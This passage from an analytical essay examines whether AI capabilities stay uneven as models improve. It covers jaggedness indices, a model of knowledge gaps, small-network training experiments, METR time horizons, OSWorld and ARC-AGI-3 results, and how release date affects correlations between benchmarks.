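Several weaknesses that once seemed typical of language models have disappeared. GPT-3, released in 2020, was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and for years afterwards mathematics was a famous example of a task outside what AI could do well. By the end of 2025, Mollick listed very hard mathematics among AI's strengths. Image generation improved similarly. In 2021, a request for a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane produced something barely recognisable. Four years later, Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw a detailed scene of otters at a whiteboard, with legible writing and hardly any spelling mistakes.

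The improvement in images also removed a bottleneck in making slide presentations. For more than a year, language models had been able to summarise a book for a presentation, but they had to write code to lay out the slides, and the results were dull. Once image quality was high enough, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a picture.

Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Developers have a strong incentive to work on such problems, so he expects a long-standing weakness to disappear suddenly and the uses it held back to follow soon after. This makes it risky to assume that a skill will stay weak because it has been weak for years.

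Toner describes a more radical version of the same objection. If AI could automate AI research, it could find and correct its own weaknesses, and jaggedness would disappear. Morris and colleagues also accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its relative weaknesses, though they expect jaggedness to last. Removing jaggedness this way depends on whether AI research requires any of the skills in which AI lags.

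The fact that models have overcome old weaknesses is strong evidence against predictions that a particular skill is out of reach. It is weaker evidence against Mollick's prediction that some unevenness will remain, because he expects each advance to leave new areas where people are needed. But if a new weakness can always replace an old one, it's hard to see what would refute his prediction. A better test is to measure the same list of skills repeatedly as models improve.

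### What the jaggedness index measures

The jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, can be used to test how uneven a model's abilities are. In Morris and colleagues' two-task example, Gemini 3 Pro had a lower index than Gemini 2.5 Pro and a higher average z-score (1.38 versus 0.49), so the newer model was both more even and more capable on these tasks.

With two tasks, the standard deviation is simply half the distance between the z-scores:

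J = |z₁ − z₂| / 2

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. A single unusual result can therefore change the index. The choice of tasks matters just as much when there are more of them. If we added nine more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99, the index would fall to 0.87. The model would be no better at visual reasoning, and the index would fall only because that skill would be one task in eleven instead of one in two.

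The spread of human scores also affects how jagged a model seems. If the people in the comparison group had the same average in visual reasoning but their scores varied half as much, the same model's z-score would fall from −1.02 to −2.04, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01.

A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because the maximum scores correspond to different z-scores. The maximum of 15 points on the mathematics competition corresponds to 2.50, while 100% on the visual test corresponds to only 1.57 because people already do well on it. On harder tests, where higher z-scores are possible, the limit of 3 on z-scores can hide differences between skills. A model more than three standard deviations above the human mean on every task has an index of 0, however large the remaining differences are. This limit is reasonable for finding where AI falls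 short of people, but not for studying whether the skills develop together.

Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose the list of skills. The first uses broad cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which gives a manageable list of ten to twenty but may leave out abilities that people lack. The second uses practical skills, which are easier to connect to real work, but the list can be extremely long. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third is based on the tasks people use AI for, which change as AI and the economy change. Researchers must also decide whether to test a model alone or with tools such as search engines and calculators, since tools may fill some of the gaps.

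### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten cognitive abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a maximum score of 100%.

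The table shows their results as a percentage of the maximum for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Processing sound | 0 | 60 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 40 | 40 |
| Processing images | 0 | 40 |
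| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but it scores zero on storing new long-term memories, such as remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. Its scores did not improve on storing memories or on retrieving knowledge, which includes avoiding made-up answers.

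The total score more than doubled between the two models, but the scores on the ten abilities did not become more even. Their standard deviation rose slightly, from 27 to 31 percentage points. It would probably have risen more if the scale had no upper limit. A model gets full marks in mathematics for matching a well-educated adult, and any ability beyond that doesn't raise its score.

This is better evidence of lasting unevenness than a collection of odd failures, because both models were tested on the same ten abilities. Reasoning rose from 0% to 70% while memory storage stayed at 0%, which fits the idea that one skill can improve without another. However, seven of the ten abilities improved. Two models are also too few to tell whether the abilities are statistically separate, since a single factor always accounts for all the variance between two models.

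Both models are now old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. GPT-5.2 came out a few months after GPT-5, and Mollick considered it much better. He thought such improvements might change the shape of the profile but would leave it jagged.

### Gaps in what a model can answer

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how an AI system can improve steadily and still fail unpredictably. The model applies to differences between similar tasks, such as two versions of a question, rather than between broad skills.

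Gans imagines all possible tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has learned the correct answers at some points, called knowledge points, which are scattered at random. For a task between two of them, it estimates the answer from the nearest known answer on each side. The correct answers follow a random path along the line, so estimates become less reliable further from a known answer. If the nearest knowledge points are at a and b, the expected squared error for a task at x is:

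error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either end of the gap and highest in the middle. The average error over a gap of length L is L/6, so it grows with the length of the gap.

Users also encounter long gaps more often than the average gap length suggests, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

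The effect is even larger when knowledge points are scattered randomly. With λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. The expected error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ), which is twice the error calculated from the average gap.

Gans treats scaling, such as training on more data or with more compute, as an increase in λ. Doubling λ halves the expected error, and adding knowledge points never makes any task worse. But the relative differences between gaps remain. If the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, a walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In the random version, the standard deviation of gap lengths equals their average however large λ becomes.

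This result depends on new knowledge points falling at random. Unevenness would shrink if developers found and filled the widest gaps first, as Mollick describes them doing with reverse salients, and grow if they added knowledge mainly where programs can check the answers. Gans notes that λ could vary between regions, in which case some regions would remain hard even when the average was high.

Relative differences can also last without mattering for a fixed purpose. In the bridge example, suppose a walker refuses to cross if the average span underfoot is longer than 6 metres. The walker would refuse the original bridge, where the average is 6.8 metres, but cross the improved one, where it is 3.4. Pueyo similarly argues that a rising level can make unevenness unimportant. The basic model is also compatible with a strong general factor, because a single number, λ, determines average reliability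 over the whole line.

Users who know where an AI is weak can use it where its weaknesses are small and avoid it where they are large. They can therefore benefit even from a system that would be too dangerous to use blindly. The consultants in the brand strategy case had no sign that GPT-4 would get their task wrong, because its answer was plausible.

### Uneven learning during training

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers another explanation, which treats each training step as a limited amount of effort that may improve some capabilities more than others. It assumes that a capability's gain from a step lies between two fixed multiples of the effort directed at it, so uneven effort tends to produce uneven gains. The paper defines jaggedness as the variance of these gains across capabilities over the course of training.

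This definition doesn't need a human baseline, but it measures something different from Morris and colleagues' index. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the z-score rose by 0.30 in mathematics and by 1.49 in visual reasoning. The variance formula gives 0.35 for these gains, which counts as uneven development. Yet the gap between the two skills shrank because visual reasoning, the weaker skill, gained more. Uneven gains can therefore make a profile smoother as well as more jagged.

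The paper also assumes that training never makes any of the capabilities under study worse. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports a case where it did. Tsiokos trained small neural networks to play a game in which the correct answers, and the intermediate steps needed to find them, are known exactly.

In each round of the game, the network receives four weights, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode determines how likely the next round's total is to be low, middling or high, and the network has to predict these probabilities. To do so reliably, it must keep track of the mode over many rounds.

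Tsiokos then used probes, simple classifiers that predict each total from the network's internal state. For slot 1, which the game required, their accuracy rose from between 26 and 37% before training on the game to 97 or 98% afterwards. For the other four slots, which the game didn't require, it fell from between 24 and 37% to between 5 and 10%. More flexible probes also did worse on those four slots after training but still averaged about 38%, so some of the information remained but was harder to extract.

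The networks also failed seriously on some inputs despite very low average errors. Their average prediction error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for success. But on the worst of a set of specially constructed histories, their probabilities were off by about as much as if they had used the wrong mode. A later set of three networks misread 473 boards, and 433 of those had slot 1 totals at or next to a boundary between categories, although only about 4% of all boards do. The average error alone would have given a user little reason to expect such failures.

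Gaps in the training data can't fully explain these results. In one comparison, Tsiokos trained networks both to predict and to calculate all five totals. When the prediction part could not use the calculated totals, three networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When he connected the two parts and kept the training data the same, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39. A network can therefore learn something useful for a task without that knowledge reaching the part that performs it.

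In another experiment, he started with a network that correctly calculated the totals for all 1,555 possible sequences of up to four weights in a slot. After a single training step on prediction alone, it got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right in three runs. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it still got at least 1,468 right. When he stopped the prediction training from changing the part that calculated the totals, all 1,555 remained correct for 200 steps. Improving one skill can damage another that it depends on, but the amount of damage depends greatly on the training method.

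These findings give the separate-skills position a mechanism, in which a network develops the abilities its training requires and may neglect or lose others. The same mechanism could also produce broad ability. In a version of the game where the correct prediction could depend on any of the five slots, the probes recovered all five totals with 88 to 95% accuracy. Tsiokos's networks had only about 40,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and he ran most conditions three times. He leaves open whether much larger systems learn this way.

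## The case for a shared trend with lasting gaps between skills

According to the third position, almost all skills improve together as newer models come out, but they started at very different levels and have stayed far apart.

In the simplest version, a skill's level in a given model is the sum of two parts:

level = shared trend + the skill's own offset

The shared trend depends on the model, and each skill has an offset from it that is the same for every model. If using a computer has a lower offset than mathematics, every model is weaker at using a computer by the same amount, but the two skills still correlate perfectly across models. This offset is equivalent to the benchmark offset in BenchPress, and factor analysis removes it before it begins looking for factors.

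To test this, researchers need a scale that applies to very different skills. METR uses the time a task takes people.

### How METR compared domains

METR first measured time horizons on its own software and research tasks, which take people between one second and 16 hours. Among models released since 2019, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. In July 2025, METR checked whether other kinds of work follow a similar trend. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments.

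METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the formula is:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The slope averages 0.6 on METR's own tasks, which gives a 35% chance of success on a task twice as long as the horizon and 23% on one four times as long.

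METR could estimate both h and β for benchmarks with published results for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups. Where only an overall score was available, METR set β to 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 2 minutes, the other half take 32 minutes, and a model scores 50% overall. Its horizon is then 8 minutes, because at that horizon the formula predicts 77% on the short tasks and 23% on the long ones, which averages to 50%. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method's result.

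The approach only works if longer tasks are harder for models, which isn't always true. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this is a poor measure of ability, since answering a question about a long video may require only a few moments of footage. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison.

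### Similar growth from different levels

In mathematics, science questions and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. Growth was not slowing in any domain.

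Poor mouse control is one possible cause of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures. But models also did badly on WebArena, which gives them the text and structure of web pages, so clicking may not be the whole explanation.

A single horizon also hides differences within a domain. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

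The data behind the cross-domain comparison are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher estimated the human times by attempting 28 questions himself, getting 24 right. For a programming benchmark, he relied on how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. Several horizons also lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark. METR considers any single result fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

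The evidence for this pattern covers a narrow range of work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't test. METR also had data on very few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether weak skills generally catch up, keep pace or stagnate.

### From a gap to a lag

If two horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the time by which one trails the other. Suppose the stronger skill's horizon is R times as long. The weaker skill needs log₂(R) doublings to get where the stronger one is now, so:

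lag = log₂(R) × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lag is about 23 months, which is where METR's "two years" comes from. The result depends at least as much on the doubling time as on the gap:

| Gap between horizons | Lag at 2 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 50-fold | 11 months | 23 months | 40 months |
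| 100-fold | 13 months | 27 months | 47 months |

Doubling the gap from 50-fold to 100-fold adds only one doubling time to the lag. Halving the doubling time halves the lag, even if the gap stays at 50-fold. Faster progress can therefore leave people less warning between a strong skill reaching a given level and a weaker skill reaching it, even if models stay just as uneven.

These figures assume that both skills need the same horizon. If an application requires 100-minute software tasks but only 10-minute computer tasks, a model with horizons of 100 minutes on software and 2 minutes on computer tasks meets the first requirement and needs a 5-fold increase to meet the second. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lag is about nine months instead of 23.

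Requiring higher reliability has the opposite effect. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that a horizon of one hour at 50% success shrinks to about 15 minutes at 80%. If the horizon doubles every four months, that 4-fold drop is a lag of eight months. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% success gives a drop of about 100-fold and a lag of 27 months, though METR has too little data at such high success rates to confirm this.

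### When the rates differ

If the rates differ, the gap changes over time. METR found that horizons doubled about every 3 months on practice problems for a mathematics competition and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Suppose two skills both start with a horizon of one hour and grow at these rates. After a year, the first horizon is 16 hours and the second is about an hour and a half. The first skill reaches an 8-hour horizon after 9 months and the second after 60, a lag of more than four years.

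As with the four invented models earlier, correlations would not show the widening gap, because both horizons rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The self-driving result is weak evidence about skills within one model, because Tesla's software is a separate system from the language models in the comparison. METR based its estimate on the distances between drivers' interventions, and drivers may turn the software on only where they expect it to work. Waymo, another self-driving company, is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed for a similar estimate.

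But even the faster domains don't clearly share a single rate. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows 4-fold, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold. Some of this two-to-six-month range is probably measurement error. If the rest is real and persists, "similar rates" is only a fair description over short periods.

### Profiles with a similar shape

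METR's comparison follows the best available model in each domain, which may differ from one domain to the next. To find out whether individual models have the same strengths and weaknesses, researchers need to test them all on the same tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* with six models from Google and OpenAI, from the small GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

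They took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of 18 cognitive abilities. They dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed. They merged the other 16 into eight, since questions that demand one ability often demand others too. They then estimated each model's level on each ability from its pattern of right and wrong answers. For every ability that a question requires, the method compares the two:

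margin = model's level − question's demand

The chance of a correct answer depends on all the margins, and the lowest ones count most, because strength in one ability only partly makes up for weakness in another.

Prunty and colleagues found that all six models had a "remarkably similar profile shape". The models' average levels were 5.6 for factual knowledge, 4.1 for social understanding and 4.0 for language, but only 2.0 for planning actions, 1.2 for instrumental reasoning and 0.3 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). The averages for the eight abilities spanned more than five units, while the models' overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7.

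This is close to what the third position predicts. Models differ in overall level (the shared trend) but have much the same strengths and weaknesses (the offsets). Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires, and used the answers to score how well each model suits 18 work activities, from analysing data to building rapport. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second on every activity, yet, as with other models, object permanence and instrumental reasoning were among their weakest abilities.

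The fit isn't exact, because the strongest models had not improved equally at everything. They differed little from the others in knowledge and language but were much better at planning and integrating information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning level was 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the next-best model. Planning was one of the weaker abilities overall, so in Gemini 3.1 Pro it had partly caught up with the other abilities.

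The size of the gaps is much less certain than the similarity between models. Prunty and colleagues defined the demand levels separately for each ability, and a 4 in one is not meant to equal a 4 in another. An unusually strict scale for object permanence would lower every model's result, which could on its own create part of the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the models share. The study has no human scores on the same scales to settle this. Its questions are mostly text. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to tell apart statistically.

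### Computer use since METR's study

Later results on computer use offer a test of METR's estimate. According to Ho, the best AI system in May 2025 completed 42.5% of OSWorld's tasks. People completed about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. Ho expected AI to exceed 85% by the end of the year.

AI did pass people, though later than Ho expected. Gentic.news reported that by June 2026, about ten models had scored above the human baseline of 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 82.8%. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent of any kind at 90.2%.

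Models can beat people at two-minute computer tasks, but computer use may still lag behind software, where models can do tasks that take hours. For a rough comparison, we can put these scores into METR's formula. Following METR, we divide the median task time by the human success rate, which gives about 2.6 minutes, and treat every task as that long. A score of 42.5% then corresponds to a horizon of about 2 minutes, and 86.0% to about 21 minutes. That is 3.5 doublings in 15 months, or about one every four months.

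At this rate, computer use would reach a horizon of 100 minutes around May 2027, about 26 months after the best models had roughly that horizon in software, so METR's estimate of two years has held up well so far. The gap in horizon length may not have narrowed much. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the best models had a software horizon of 16 hours by August, that was still about 45 times the horizon for computer use.

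This calculation could easily be off by a factor of two or more. It uses a single task length and compares two versions of the benchmark, and a score of 86% on short tasks is weak evidence about performance on 20-minute ones.

OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark made up of long workflows, gives more direct evidence about long tasks. It awards partial credit for unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 20.3% on it, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, despite being well above the human baseline on the older benchmark. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the model of that name on a subset of tasks that work offline. For many purposes, partial credit makes such scores look better than they are. On a modified version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.7% of tasks, according to Steel.dev. Models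 had thus overtaken people on short computer tasks but still failed to finish most long ones, as one would expect if the length of task they could complete were short but growing steadily.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was far less gradual. The ARC Prize Foundation designs the ARC-AGI benchmarks to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and even the goal. People can solve all of the games.

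When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the same setup, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

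ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on the setup. On the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%. That rose to 99.9% on a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. There, it also used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Much of its remaining weakness on the standard setup therefore came from how it kept track of earlier work.

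Scores on the two benchmarks show how far apart related skills can be. These examples come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which includes scores from the alternative setup:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |

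Nineteen models on the full list have scores on both benchmarks, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, higher than the median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Despite this high correlation, Inkling 2 Small had a large gap between its two scores, solving most of the puzzles and almost none of the games.

But the gap did not last among the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol was 85 percentage points worse at the games than at the puzzles, and less than two months later GPT-6 Astra, with the alternative setup, had almost full marks on both. A gap in percentage points is a poor guide to the lag because scores follow an S-shaped curve, so they can stay near zero while a skill improves and then rise quickly. Without a scale like METR's, we can't tell how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from steady improvement passing through a narrow range of difficulty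 and how much came from one skill catching up with the others.

The two cases support different versions of the third position. Computer use seems to have trailed software by a roughly constant ratio, as the simple formula predicts. On ARC-AGI-3, a weakness that had looked extreme disappeared within months. Models may always be far behind in some skills, but this doesn't mean any particular skill will stay behind for long.

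### Developers work on the weaknesses that tests reveal

Researchers built prominent benchmarks for both computer use and the skills ARC-AGI-3 tests, which gave developers scores to improve and a reason to do so. These skills are therefore not a random sample of weak skills.

The incentives to improve on ARC-AGI-3 were explicit. Midway through its 2026 competition, ARC Prize awarded $37,500 for the best open-source solutions, partly to encourage further work on the benchmark. Tufa Labs took first place in that round and later won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI responded too, publishing a post in July titled *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. OpenAI says the changes reflect how people use its models and do not target the benchmark, but anyone examining those settings probably wouldn't have looked so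 closely if the score had been high.

This selection biases the evidence. Benchmark designers look for tasks that models fail, so new benchmarks tend to show larger gaps than a random sample of tasks would. Developers then work on those tasks, so the gaps on well-known benchmarks probably close faster than gaps nobody measures. METR raises the related concern about its own comparison that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in domains where models are about to improve. Researchers also prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, and such tasks are easier to train on.

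A lag of two years for computer use, or of a few months for ARC-AGI-3, is therefore best treated as an estimate for skills that many developers are trying to improve. Weak skills without a benchmark could take much longer to catch up. They could also improve just as fast if they benefit from the same general progress, but there are no scores to show it.

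## How much of the correlation comes from the choice of models and tests

A correlation across models depends on which models are included. A leading model from 2026 will beat GPT-2, from 2019, on practically every test, and including such pairs raises all the correlations. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own median correlation of 0.73. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so they correlate strongly with almost any other benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and models that close in age can easily rank differently from one test to the next.

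The choice of tests matters too, because similar tests will tend to correlate whichever models take them. If the general factor disappeared in a fairer sample of models and tests, there would be little reason to think that one factor explains most differences between models.

### Removing the effect of release date

Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.73 with each other, and that each correlates at 0.8 with release date. To remove the effect of date, we fit a straight line to each test's scores over time and record how far above or below the line each model is. The correlation between these leftovers is the partial correlation. There is also a formula for it:

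partial correlation = (r_AB − r_A × r_B) / √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the tests, and r_A and r_B are their correlations with date. The result is (0.73 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.25. Among models of the same age, a good result on one test would then only weakly predict a good result on the other. If every pair among 15 tests correlated at 0.25, the first principal component would explain 30% of the variance instead of 75%.

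A correlation of 0.8 with date is realistic. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Single tests usually follow date less closely. In Krakauer's data, date accounts for 47 to 72% of the variance in each of five tests, which corresponds to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85. Small differences within this range matter a lot:

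| Each test's correlation with date | What remains of a correlation of 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.03 |

In practice, researchers who removed the effect of date found much more correlation left over than in the 0.25 example. Krakauer did this for the 19 models in his table with complete scores on five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance before the adjustment, with nearly equal weights on all five tests, and 77% afterwards. All ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive after the adjustment, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90 with an average of 0.71.

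So much correlation remained because these tests correlated more strongly with one another than with date. A first component that explains 90% of the variance with nearly equal weights implies an average correlation of about 0.87. The formula leaves a positive correlation whenever r_AB is larger than r_A × r_B.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. It used the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models in the same way. The leaderboard had complete scores on 12 tests for 96 configurations. One model can have several configurations, with different settings for how long it reasons. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Removing the effect of date lowered the first factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance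 that a fall of 15 percentage points would confirm a large effect of date, so the fall of 14.9 points narrowly missed the threshold.

### Size and compute

Models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size and training compute. These differences also put models in the same order on most tests, so removing the effect of release date alone may not be enough. Zhu also removed the effect of compute for the models with published estimates, and this lowered the first factor's share only slightly further.

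Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size instead. He used 19 reasoning tasks and 4,395 open models, whose developers publish parameter counts. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative.

Kearns concludes that the general factor in such data is illusory and mostly a proxy for model size. His correlations support a weaker conclusion, since a correlation of 0.48 is still well above zero. In his standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance, but size accounted for less than half of the differences between models on that factor. When he added size to the analysis and transformed the scores, the dominant factor split into several, the two largest explaining 41% and 36%. But transforming the scores without adding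 size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%). The transformation therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

A factor that closely tracks model size could also be real, because larger models may well be better at most things. Controlling for size only shows how strongly skills correlate among models of similar size.

### When to leave release date in

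Whether to control for release date depends on the question. Someone choosing between two models released this month may want to know whether the one that is better at coding is also better at chemistry. It makes sense to control for date in this case, because a correlation due to differences in the models' ages would mislead them.

An estimate of how long one skill will lag behind another should not control for release date, because the shared upward trend is why skills reach a given level together. In the invented table of four models, coding and chemistry both reach the human average with Model 3 because both rise steadily. If developers had released those models at equal intervals, every score would lie exactly on its trend line. Removing the effect of date would then leave no differences to correlate and no information about when each skill reaches the human average.

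Zhu similarly explains that adjusting for date also removes real progress, because later models have better data, algorithms and training. The adjusted figures therefore understate how closely skills have moved together over the years.

A shared trend is still poor evidence that one skill depends on another. A child's height and the family car's mileage may correlate almost perfectly for ten years because both increase over time, even though neither affects the other. Two AI skills could likewise improve together because developers worked on both, then stop improving together once developers lost interest in one. Correlations that remain after controlling for date are better evidence of a lasting link, though they could also arise because some developers have more money and talent to devote to every skill.

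### Whether the general factor has weakened

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a rise and fall of the general factor. To look for one, he divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the same tests without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
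| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks developers followed the same recipe until early 2024, training ever larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, and others concentrated on code or tool use. If this is right, the strong general factor may be specific to that earlier period, and we should expect skills to become less correlated.

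The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer ran a permutation test on the other periods, shuffling each test's scores among the models to see how large a first component would arise by chance. With seven models and four tests, shuffled scores gave a first component of at least 64% in one run out of twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. He could not run the permutation test for the last period, and he calls that period's result descriptive. The permutation test did not confirm a second component in any analysis where he could run it.

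The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has slightly better support. It also appears when GPQA Diamond is included, with a fall from 92% to 77% and seven models in each period. But correlations can fall like this even if the relationship between skills stays the same.

One reason is range restriction. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it is a much poorer guide to who plays best. For AI models, suppose that each score is the sum of general capability, with standard deviation G across models, and a part specific to the test, with standard deviation S. The correlation between two such tests is:

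r = G² / (G² + S²)

If G is three times S, the correlation is 0.90. If the next group of models is half as spread out in general capability, G is 1.5 times S and the correlation falls to 0.69. If G equals S, the correlation is 0.50. Krakauer's average correlations of 0.90, 0.73 and 0.43 are therefore consistent with an unchanged general factor in groups of models that are increasingly similar in capability. This is plausible, since his table contains only major releases and the third period covers six months.

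Saturation has a similar effect. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, so the remaining differences come mostly from luck and mislabelled questions, which don't correlate with anything. Between the second and third periods, the average score in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80%. Zhu cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often.

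Krakauer finds that HumanEval correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggests that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But HumanEval correlates at more than 0.75 with the original MMLU, even after he removes the effect of date. A more likely explanation for the low correlation is that few older models have MMLU-Pro scores, and leading models already solved about nine in ten HumanEval problems by the time MMLU-Pro came out.

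Krakauer also reports that adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-test data changed the first component's direction by 6.4 degrees, much more than adding most other models did. He considers this his most consequential result. But two directions 6.4 degrees apart are almost the same (the cosine of the angle is 0.994), so the component still measured practically the same thing.

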